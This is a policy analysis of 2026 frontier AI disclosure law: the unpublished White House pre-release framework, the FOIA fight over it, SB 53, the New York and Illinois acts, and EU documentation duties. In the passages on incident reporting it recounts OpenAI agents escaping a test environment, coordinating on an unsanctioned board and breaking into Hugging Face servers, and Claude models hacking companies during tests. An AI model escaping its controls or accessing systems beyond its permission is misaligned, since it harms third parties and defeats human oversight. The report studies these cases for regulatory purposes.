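On 3 August, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the administration had finished the framework by its deadline. The official would not describe it, saying that although it was unclassified, that did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that several large technology companies had travelled to Washington to review what she called the current draft. The companies being reviewed have therefore seen at least a version of the rules, but their customers, smaller competitors and outside evaluators have not.

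Protect Democracy requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It also asked who was taking part and what legal authority the programme relied on. It sued four agencies on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as one for models whose developers do not release their code, a limit that does not appear in the executive order.

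The government's first release of records, in September, ran to 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, obtained a copy and reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. He learned almost nothing except that the head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the US chief technology officer had been part of the discussions.

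Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. On 10 September, CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished. The Information later reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration had declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September.

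The refusal came with an index of what the government was withholding, and the index is the best public evidence about the framework. It is dated 30 October, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes it in detail. It lists 30 records totalling 60 pages:

- a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
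- a seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, which the government identifies as the record on its legal authority
- 28 records, nearly all emails to AI companies, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model

The government withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1, which by statute protects only properly classified records. That seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August that the material was unclassified. Officials may have classified the document afterwards, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claim as of 6 November.

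The government says the partner names in the 28 records about trusted partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a practice the executive order does not mention. Federal officials therefore receive information about who will use a model as well as access to the model itself.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, raises basic questions that remain open: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If taking part means giving American officials exclusive early access, the UK's AI Security Institute might have to wait for models it would otherwise have tested before release. That would also matter to the public, because the UK institute publishes more about its tests than other government evaluators do.

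### Whether this amounts to licensing

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, appeared on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. Its author had argued when Trump signed the executive order that the supposedly voluntary programme would create an involuntary system of approval, and he saw the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

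The Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion in August. It accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did, because the action against Anthropic threatens every other developer. OpenAI received its request within two weeks of Anthropic losing its best products on 90 minutes' notice. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the piece on open questions, so the two should count as one source. His agreement with the Foundation for American Innovation is stronger evidence, since the Center and the Foundation usually disagree about regulation.

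The administration rejects this description. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published as GPT-5.6 was about to become generally available, a White House official disputed that the government had given OpenAI a "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, and release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The official also cited the executive order as barring mandatory licensing. This slightly overstates the order, since section 3(c) withholds one source of authority and does not affect the others.

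The withheld emails fit parts of both accounts. They run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was still sending companies the names of approved partners ten weeks after the official's denial. But the official was denying that the government approves public launches. The index describes approval for early access, which the executive order provides for. The emails support Altman's reported description of the preview, but they do not show that OpenAI needed permission for the general release in July.

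A clearer test would be a developer that declined a request, released its model on schedule and suffered no consequences. Without such a case, it is probably fairest to say that participation is legally voluntary but that the government has given developers good reason to fear refusing. OpenAI's public objection suggests that it would have preferred a different launch, but its decision to comply doesn't prove that the government threatened it. A company may also comply to keep good relations with a large customer, or because it shares the security concern.

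Critics also object that the system lacks protections normally found in a real licensing law, which would have to define the products it covers, publish its criteria and let rejected applicants appeal. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), the legal scholar J. Benton Heath argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The Center for American Progress offers a deliberately partisan example: before an election, an administration could designate one party's national committee as a trusted partner and leave out the other without outsiders knowing. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the present secrecy would make it difficult to find out.

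Some secrecy is justified. A published test of hacking ability would help a developer train its model to score below the threshold, and a detailed account of what a model can break into would help attackers. Protect Democracy accepts this and says it wants the procedure, the terms for companies and the criteria for choosing partners, not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The government has not publicly explained why it must withhold all seven pages of the procedure, though it might have a good security reason to withhold a few passages.

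### The September accord and the Clayton task force

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with the White House about how they manage risk. Its four elements are internal controls, internal checks on those controls, outside auditors and oversight by the company's board. The design resembles the way large companies check their own financial accounts.

Suppose a developer has an internal control, a rule that no model goes on sale until a specialist team has tested whether it helps with biological weapons. A separate group inside the company checks that the team ran all the tests rather than skipping some to meet a launch date. An outside auditor then examines whether the rule and the checking work, and the board hears about any failures and can order changes. If each part works, the directors will know much more about the company's safety testing.

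The accord does not require anyone to publish the audits, sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise, and has no body to enforce it. By contrast, the law requires listed companies to publish audited financial accounts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can take them to court if the figures are false. Under the accord, an auditor could find that a developer had released a model before finishing its tests and tell the board, and no further action might follow.

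The accord is therefore voluntary, though breaking it might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers, and investors can sue over false statements. A company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it would risk both. Someone would first have to discover the breach, and without published audits that would probably take a leak or a visible accident.

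A federal task force led by Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, is planning a system for reporting AI incidents. Unlike a test result, an incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, often in conditions that no tester had thought of.

An incident in July shows why the details of such a system matter. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during internal tests and gained unauthorised access to the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, published an analysis done at OpenAI's invitation and based on about 1,300 records of the AI agents' actions. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that about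 700 had taken part in the attack.

The public therefore received a detailed account within about six weeks. Protect Democracy contrasts this with the government's secrecy and argues that companies and evaluators now working on the problem cannot tell whether the federal framework tests for it. The comparison is fair, but the victim was another company, so the attack would have been hard to keep quiet. A reporting system would add more when a developer could contain the damage and say nothing. It would also have to include models still being tested, because a duty to report that began at release would not have covered the Hugging Face attack.

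### Proposals for a federal duty

Only Congress can give a disclosure duty a firmer basis than a president's preference. Members have made several proposals, which differ in whether they would require developers to publish information, require them to submit to a review, or give officials power over a model's release.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House proposal from June 2026, is a discussion draft. Sponsors circulate such drafts for comment before introducing a bill, so it has no legal force and can change substantially. The Congressional Research Service says it outlines transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models. It would therefore cover both what developers disclose and how their models are tested, which no federal statute does now.

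A Senate bill would require disclosure and have the FTC enforce it. That would close a gap in the September accord, since the FTC has investigators and lawyers who could pursue a company that broke the rules. The FTC usually polices what companies tell consumers, so it is well placed to notice a missing or misleading document. It would need technical help to judge whether a reported test of a model's hacking ability was sound.

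Another bill would have made safety reviews mandatory, unlike the accord, which applies to companies that chose to sign it. Opponents in Congress blocked the bill on 29 September, the day the six companies signed the accord. The Congressional Research Service also mentions an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

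Reviews can produce a lot of information without making any of it public. Under a bill that requires an evaluation but not its publication, the public would learn about as much as it did under the 2023 order, although officials might learn much more.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The court requirement would be a large gain for developers compared with the treatment Anthropic received in June, because a judge would hear the government's reasons before a model could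 be blocked. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

The Center for American Progress would accept letting the government temporarily restrict models if Congress attached conditions, including mandatory disclosure of the restriction, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. It names the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of these problems. Under its approach, both the government and the developer would have to make disclosures. If such a law had existed in June, Commerce would have had to reveal that it had restricted the two models, and Anthropic could have asked a court to examine why.

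Whether a federal law would override state law matters for disclosure because state laws now supply most of the American legal duties to publish safety information about frontier models. Congress could, for example, require every frontier developer to file its safety framework and test results confidentially with a federal agency, and bar states from imposing their own disclosure rules. Officials would then learn more than they do today, but the public would lose documents it can currently read. A federal law that set a minimum and let states require more would avoid this loss, but developers would still face several sets of rules, which is their main complaint about the current system.

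An executive order cannot displace a valid state law without authority from Congress. The November elections have not changed the legal position. The Congress elected in 2024 sits until 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### The 2023 duty and the 2026 practice compared

| | 2023 duty | 2026 practice |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The Commerce Department | Intelligence, cybersecurity and White House officials, then selected partners |
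| Content | Reports on training plans, security, model weights and red-team results | Access to the model for a test of hacking ability, and customer lists |
| Which models | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Above a classified score |
| Compulsion | A legal duty under the Defense Production Act | No legal duty, but a credible fear of export controls |
| Publicity | Public rules, confidential reports | Unpublished rules, unpublished results |

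The 2026 practice gives officials better evidence in one respect, because they can now test the model themselves. Under the White House's 2023 order, they would have read a developer's account of its own tests. If the NSA runs its own benchmark and reaches its own conclusion, that is closer to independent evaluation. It still falls short of the full standard because the developer can withhold the model and the public never sees the findings.

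In other respects, the 2026 framework gives officials less than the 2023 order did. The 2023 duty began when a developer planned training, months before there was anything to test, and it covered protection against theft throughout. The 2026 framework offers access to a model under development, but developers don't have to disclose the model until they choose to. A developer that used a powerful model only internally, and never planned to give it to partners, would not trigger the 30-day period.

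The two approaches would also cover different models. A general-purpose model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations but weak at hacking would have exceeded the 2023 order's interim threshold, though it probably doesn't meet the 2026 test. A distilled model trained with 10^24 operations and very good at hacking would have been below the interim threshold, but the new framework could cover it if its developer volunteered. The 2023 order required a report for a specialised biology model trained with 2 × 10^23 operations, mainly on DNA sequences, and the 2026 framework has no provision for such a model.

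The public could not read developers' reports under either system. Under the 2023 order, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its questions in a proposed rule, estimated the hours of work involved and invited comments. Think tanks and companies could therefore point out questions that were missing or excessive. Nobody outside the government and the companies it has consulted can do this for the 2026 framework.

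## What state laws make developers publish

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information. Only the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is in force so far. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and the other two states copied most of its wording. The laws give the public summaries of safety assessments, which the 2023 federal order would have sent only to officials. They require developers to disclose very little about how they trained their models.

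### Who SB 53 covers

The act applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations or has begun a training run intended to reach that scale. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

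Almost all of those duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage. A chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time, would fall outside the definition however much total harm it did.

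### What large developers must publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognise a dangerous ability, the safeguards it then applies, the protection of unreleased weights, its response to incidents, and the risks of using its own models internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

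A developer must also follow the framework it publishes. Before 2026 frameworks were voluntary, and a company that ignored its own risked little more than embarrassment. Now the attorney general can sue. But the developer still chooses the standard it is held to. Suppose one company promises four weeks of biological-weapons testing before each release and does three, while another promises "appropriate" testing and does two days. The more careful company has broken the law, and the other probably hasn't. Lawyers will notice this, and frameworks will likely become vaguer as a result.

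The other public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it releases a new model. Every frontier developer, large or not, must give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in a system card instead of a separate document.

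The report does not have to include the model's size, the computing power used, the training methods or the training data, which a separate California law covers. It provides more information about evaluations. A public health official, for example, would learn that the developer had assessed the risk of biological weapons and could read a summary of what it found. But the act does not require the developer to name the tests, identify the version it tested, or explain how hard its testers tried.

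The act requires a summary of "The extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and a developer could comply by reporting that none were. The framework must describe the developer's approach to "Using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks", but a developer could write that it relies on its own staff. SB 53 requires outside testing only if the developer's framework promises it. According to a 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to the bill would have required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The law that Governor Newsom signed does not include this requirement.

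A developer may black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. This is sensible, because readers who know that something is missing can ask about it. But no one outside the company has to approve the redactions in advance.

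### What only officials see

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. A developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, as with the test results in the 2023 order. This gap is smaller than the order's because the developer's published framework must explain how it assesses internal risks, and a developer that skips the assessment violates its own framework.

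Frontier developers of any size must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office. The act recognises four kinds:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

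Developers don't have to report deception that happens in a test designed to provoke it, such as when a model hides its actions because a red team told it to. They may well have to report a model that hides its actions from the company's monitoring software while doing ordinary coding work, even if nobody was hurt.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public can submit reports too. The reports stay confidential, but from 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual account of the incidents it has reviewed, with names removed and figures combined. Because so few companies are above the compute threshold, officials may find it hard to write an informative account without identifying them.

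Officials might also learn of problems from employees. A frontier developer may not punish employees for reporting, or bar them by contract from reporting, what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

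This whistleblower provision protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who found a problem while working on billing software would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The provision applies to reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to journalists. It does not protect an outside evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement, because the evaluator is not an employee.

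### Penalties

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation. A developer violates the law if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, doesn't follow its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

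A million dollars is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, and far less for the leading companies. The publicity and legal discovery from a lawsuit are probably a greater deterrent. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones must report incidents and publish a basic transparency report but face no fine under this clause if they don't. California might be able to use its general laws on unlawful business practices against them.

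### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a different bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Hochul objected that it lacked "adequate specificity" and signed it that December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing power, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced that test with California's. The Illinois General Assembly followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

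| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Compute line | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue line for large developers | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" them | As in California |
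| Risk summaries with a new model | Yes | Yes | Yes, in machine-readable form |
| Outside evaluators | State the extent of their involvement | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Confidential summaries of internal risks | Normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Same | Same |
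| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Public list of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The three laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. A developer that publishes one document to satisfy all three will presumably follow the strictest version of each rule.

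New York's main addition is a power to make further rules. An office within its Department of Financial Services will administer the act and may consider extra reporting or publication requirements where they would help safety and transparency. If the first transparency reports are vague about which version of a model the developer tested, the office could try to require that detail without new legislation. California's emergency office has no comparable power over what developers publish. New York's act gives employees less protection than California's because it has no whistleblower section of its own.

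Illinois protects the same narrow group of employees as California but also amends its general whistleblower law. The new clause bars any employer from retaliating against an employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the act. Unlike some neighbouring clauses, it doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure. An engineer who took evidence to a newspaper might therefore have some protection, although a court could read the clause more narrowly.

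New York and Illinois will also require large developers to register. Each developer must file a statement naming its owners and contacts and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. Each state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, which outsiders will be able to check against the published frameworks.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois requires an independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies as the main way the state goes beyond California and New York. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large if that is later, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The title of DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) refers to "third-party audits of AI models", which is slightly misleading because the auditor need not test any model.

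Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a specialist team will test every model's ability to help with biological weapons before release. The auditor finds in the records that the team tested a version from early March, but the company then trained the model further and released it three weeks later without testing it again. The audit report should describe this as a deviation and include the company's reasons and a recommendation. The company could pass if the team had tested the right version as promised, even if the test was poorly designed.

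The act partly protects the auditor's independence. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have technical expertise available and gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. It can be required to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. This would slow the work, but it is understandable for material that a rival or a foreign government would like to steal.

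The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The public will therefore see at least part of what the auditor found, which the voluntary audits in the September accord with the White House do not guarantee. The developer still selects and pays the auditor and makes the redactions itself. Officials who ask for the report are also entitled only to a redacted version. The audit is more independent than an in-house review but less independent than an inspection by a regulator in terms of who chooses the work, who pays for it and who may publish the results.

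The audit is also limited to compliance with the section on frameworks and published reports, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor would check whether the company had followed its own procedure for identifying incidents, which may catch most failures, but wouldn't necessarily have to decide whether it had met the 72-hour deadline.

The Daily Herald reports that lawmakers clarified the auditors' qualifications and what the audit must cover after Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and others raised concerns. It says they also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. The delay matters more for the audit than for the framework, because California already requires large developers to publish a framework.

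### Cases near the edge

A model whose pre-training uses 9.6 × 10^25 operations falls just under the threshold. All three states also count later training, so about 4 per cent more would take the model over the threshold, and heavy reinforcement learning could easily add that much. If the developer stops short of it, none of these duties applies, however good the model is at hacking. A small distilled model is probably exempt too, because the definitions do not clearly count the computing power that went into the stronger model's answers. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

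Another gap in the rules involves companies that have raised billions from investors but have little revenue. Such a company might train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and release it with $50 million in revenue. It would have to publish the basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would not need a safety framework, and it could leave its risk assessments and their results out of the report. The revenue threshold is meant to spare small firms, but revenue is a worse measure of size for AI laboratories than for most businesses, because some laboratories can afford enormous training runs long before they have customers. A subsidiary of a rich company would not be spared in this way, because its affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold.

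State disclosure laws would be hard to enforce against the foreign developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. None of the definitions limits the duties to American companies. The acts define deployment as making a model available for others to use and copy, which includes posting its weights online. New York's act applies only if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A Chinese company with enough revenue and a large enough model would therefore seem to have to produce a framework and a risk summary. But a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American office or assets, and can't recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

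If someone downloads a model, removes its safeguards and causes an incident, the original developer may know nothing about it. Governor Hochul's signing memorandum, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows the developer's report to describe the limits of its knowledge in such a case. A draft from the Illinois General Assembly would have specified who counts as the developer of a modified model, but the enacted definition omits that passage. The person who modified the model would usually fall outside the laws' definitions of a developer, because these depend on how much computing power a person used, and removing safeguards takes very little.

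A company that uses a powerful model only internally doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because that duty begins with deployment. Officials should still learn something, because the company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, its framework must cover extensive internal use, and if it is large it must give the state confidential summaries of the risks. This is one of the more useful parts of SB 53, since the current federal framework has nothing comparable for models used only internally. Giving a model to outside evaluators isn't deployment if evaluation is the main purpose, but giving it to 20 business customers for their own use, as OpenAI did with the GPT-5.6 preview, seems to be. The report would then be due by the start of the preview, before most of the public could use the model.

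Updates are harder to classify. A developer must publish a new transparency report with a "substantially modified version" of a released model, and its own framework explains how it decides what is substantial. A spelling fix clearly doesn't qualify, and a month of reinforcement learning that doubled the model's success at finding software flaws should, but the developer has a lot of discretion over changes between those extremes. Weakening the filters around a model would also make the product more dangerous for users, but it probably wouldn't count as a modification because the model itself wouldn't change.

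### Which of the 2026 break-ins developers had to report

After the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, Anthropic reported that Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. Although these look like exactly the events an incident-reporting law should cover, most of SB 53's definition of an incident doesn't fit them. Nobody appears to have died or been injured, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion.

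The remaining possible reason to report is deception. OpenAI's agents got around controls outside any test known to have been designed to provoke that behaviour. If they deceived the company in the process, and if the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI had 15 days from discovery to tell the Office of Emergency Services. Reasonable lawyers could disagree on both points. An agent that exploits a flaw in its test environment has evaded a control, but it may not have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer. That depends on details such as whether it disguised what it was doing. Anthropic's cases are easier to judge because the company found no attempt at concealment in its own September assessment. If that is right, SB 53 probably didn't require a report.

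New York and Illinois set stricter deadlines than California but cover the same four kinds of incident. Even if their laws had been in force, those states would have received any required report sooner but no additional reports. If California did receive a report, the public has no right to see it.

Other laws cover only some of the remaining incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer by Merken and Scarcella (2026), notes that securities rules give public companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they decide it is material to investors. Those rules don't cover privately held developers. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data, so a developer could have to give notice if a break-in reached customer records. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company that finds alarming behaviour in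 testing may have no clear obligation to tell the public. SB 53's deception clause can require a report on some such behaviour before anyone is harmed, but the office that receives the report keeps it confidential.

The definition is too narrow. If a model breaks into another company's servers, its developer's controls have failed, and officials should be told whether or not the model lied. A simple fix would be to require developers to report any unauthorised access to an outside system. Developers would object that this would include trivial events, such as an agent guessing the password to a test account, but a minimum level of seriousness could exclude most of those.

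### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 does not create an official register of developers that have complied, so anyone who wants to know whether a developer has published its framework has to work out whether the act covers the company and then look for the document on its website. According to the act's findings, the major developers had already made a practice of publishing frameworks, but "not all developers" gave consistent and sufficient information. In December 2025, shortly before the duty to publish began, Anthropic published a framework written specifically for the act.

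In February 2026 The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied this and said the safeguards applied only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods. They disagreed about how to interpret a document that OpenAI had written and could rewrite, which is the weakness of letting each developer set its own standard. But the dispute was possible only because the framework was public and OpenAI had a legal duty to follow it.

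The state's first major action followed the Hugging Face break-in. By September the California Department of Justice had opened a formal investigation, and at the end of that month it served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). A subpoena can compel a company to hand over records it would not put in a system card. The office also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

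On 15 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It is too early to call the suit a test of SB 53. The accusation of misleading the public resembles the act's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, but California's older consumer protection laws also forbid deception, and the accusation of endangering the public goes well beyond disclosure. No court seems to have imposed a penalty under the act in its first year.

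Bonta appears to want more than disclosure. He and a state senator have proposed a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks with what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls "speed limits".

### "Trust but verify"

The idea behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which summed up its approach as "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make the case for this approach after a year of the law. They argue that AI changes so fast that detailed rules may lock in bad policy, but that waiting for better evidence could leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to avoid both problems by producing the evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and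 disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies get the power to check.

It is a good argument for starting with disclosure, and the Hugging Face case gives it some support, because events that looked hypothetical when the legislature debated the bill are now documented. The word "verify" is the weak part, because SB 53 gives the emergency office reports but no right to examine a model, and no auditor has to look at a developer's records until the Illinois rule begins in 2028. The attorney general can investigate with a subpoena, but usually does so after something has gone wrong.

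Singer and colleagues accept much of this. They write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could speed up progress so much that a yearly review of definitions can't keep up. They see SB 53 as a first step and think the choices officials make in implementing it, such as how much detail they expect in a framework, will matter for years.

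Three people who worked on the Carnegie study have since taken jobs with interested parties. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, also co-led the earlier California report and now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser, has moved to OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California emergency office that receives the reports. All three finished their work on the study before moving, and the study discloses the moves. However, some of its writers were assessing a design they had helped to create.

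Mandated transparency also has support from people who are usually wary of regulation. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, calls it "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. He also sees value in holding developers to their safety commitments. This is close to the Carnegie view, and agreement between the two institutions makes it harder to dismiss these laws as partisan. But calling transparency a starting point is a limited endorsement that leaves open whether the next step should be more detailed reports, compulsory testing or neither.

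On a more sceptical reading, the laws have changed little. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* observes that much of SB 53 turns into law what major companies already claimed to do, which holds them to the same rules more than it creates new duties. This is largely right for the published documents, since a company that already released a framework and a detailed system card had little to add. The confidential summaries of internal risks, the incident deadlines and the ban on misleading statements are newer, and they matter most when a company would rather stay quiet. SB 53's main achievement so far has probably been to make it harder for large developers to abandon practices they already had.

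## What the European Union requires developers to document

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document more about their models than any American law does, but most of that documentation goes only to officials. The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, even if it is based elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google must therefore provide the European Commission, the EU's executive body, with documents that they don't have to provide to any US federal agency. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until a year later, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

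### What every developer must document

Article 53 of the Act sets out the basic duties. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a developer must:

1. keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and hand it over if the Commission's AI Office or a national authority asks
2. give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do
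3. adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
4. publish a summary of the content it used for training

*Annex XI*, as reproduced on the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's website about the Act, requires the technical documentation to cover the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods and main design choices, the type and origin of the data, how the developer filtered it, the computing power used and the energy consumed. California requires almost none of this in developers' transparency reports. An official could use the documentation to investigate a novelist's suspicion that a company had copied her books, although the annex requires the data's origin and main characteristics, not a list of works.

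The annex is weaker on evaluation. The developer of an ordinary model must record its evaluation results, but Article 53 doesn't require any particular test. Only the annex's second section, which applies to the most powerful models, requires a detailed account of evaluation methods, results and red-team tests. The first section's requirements depend on "the size and risk profile of the model", so the developer of a small model can write less.

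Developers must keep this documentation up to date and provide it on request, but they don't have to file it anywhere. For the first year, nobody could penalize a developer for refusing a request, so a developer could have kept incomplete documentation, or none, with little risk of being caught.

Developers must give a shorter list of information to companies that build on their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Annex XII*, a firm making a medical chatbot should receive the number of parameters, the acceptable use policy, the formats the model accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. The annex does not list computing power or test results. The firm could argue that it needs to know how well the model answers medical questions to understand the model's limitations, and the general wording of Article 53 supports that argument. But the developer may withhold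 trade secrets and confidential business information.

Article 53 exempts free and open-source models from the first two duties if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

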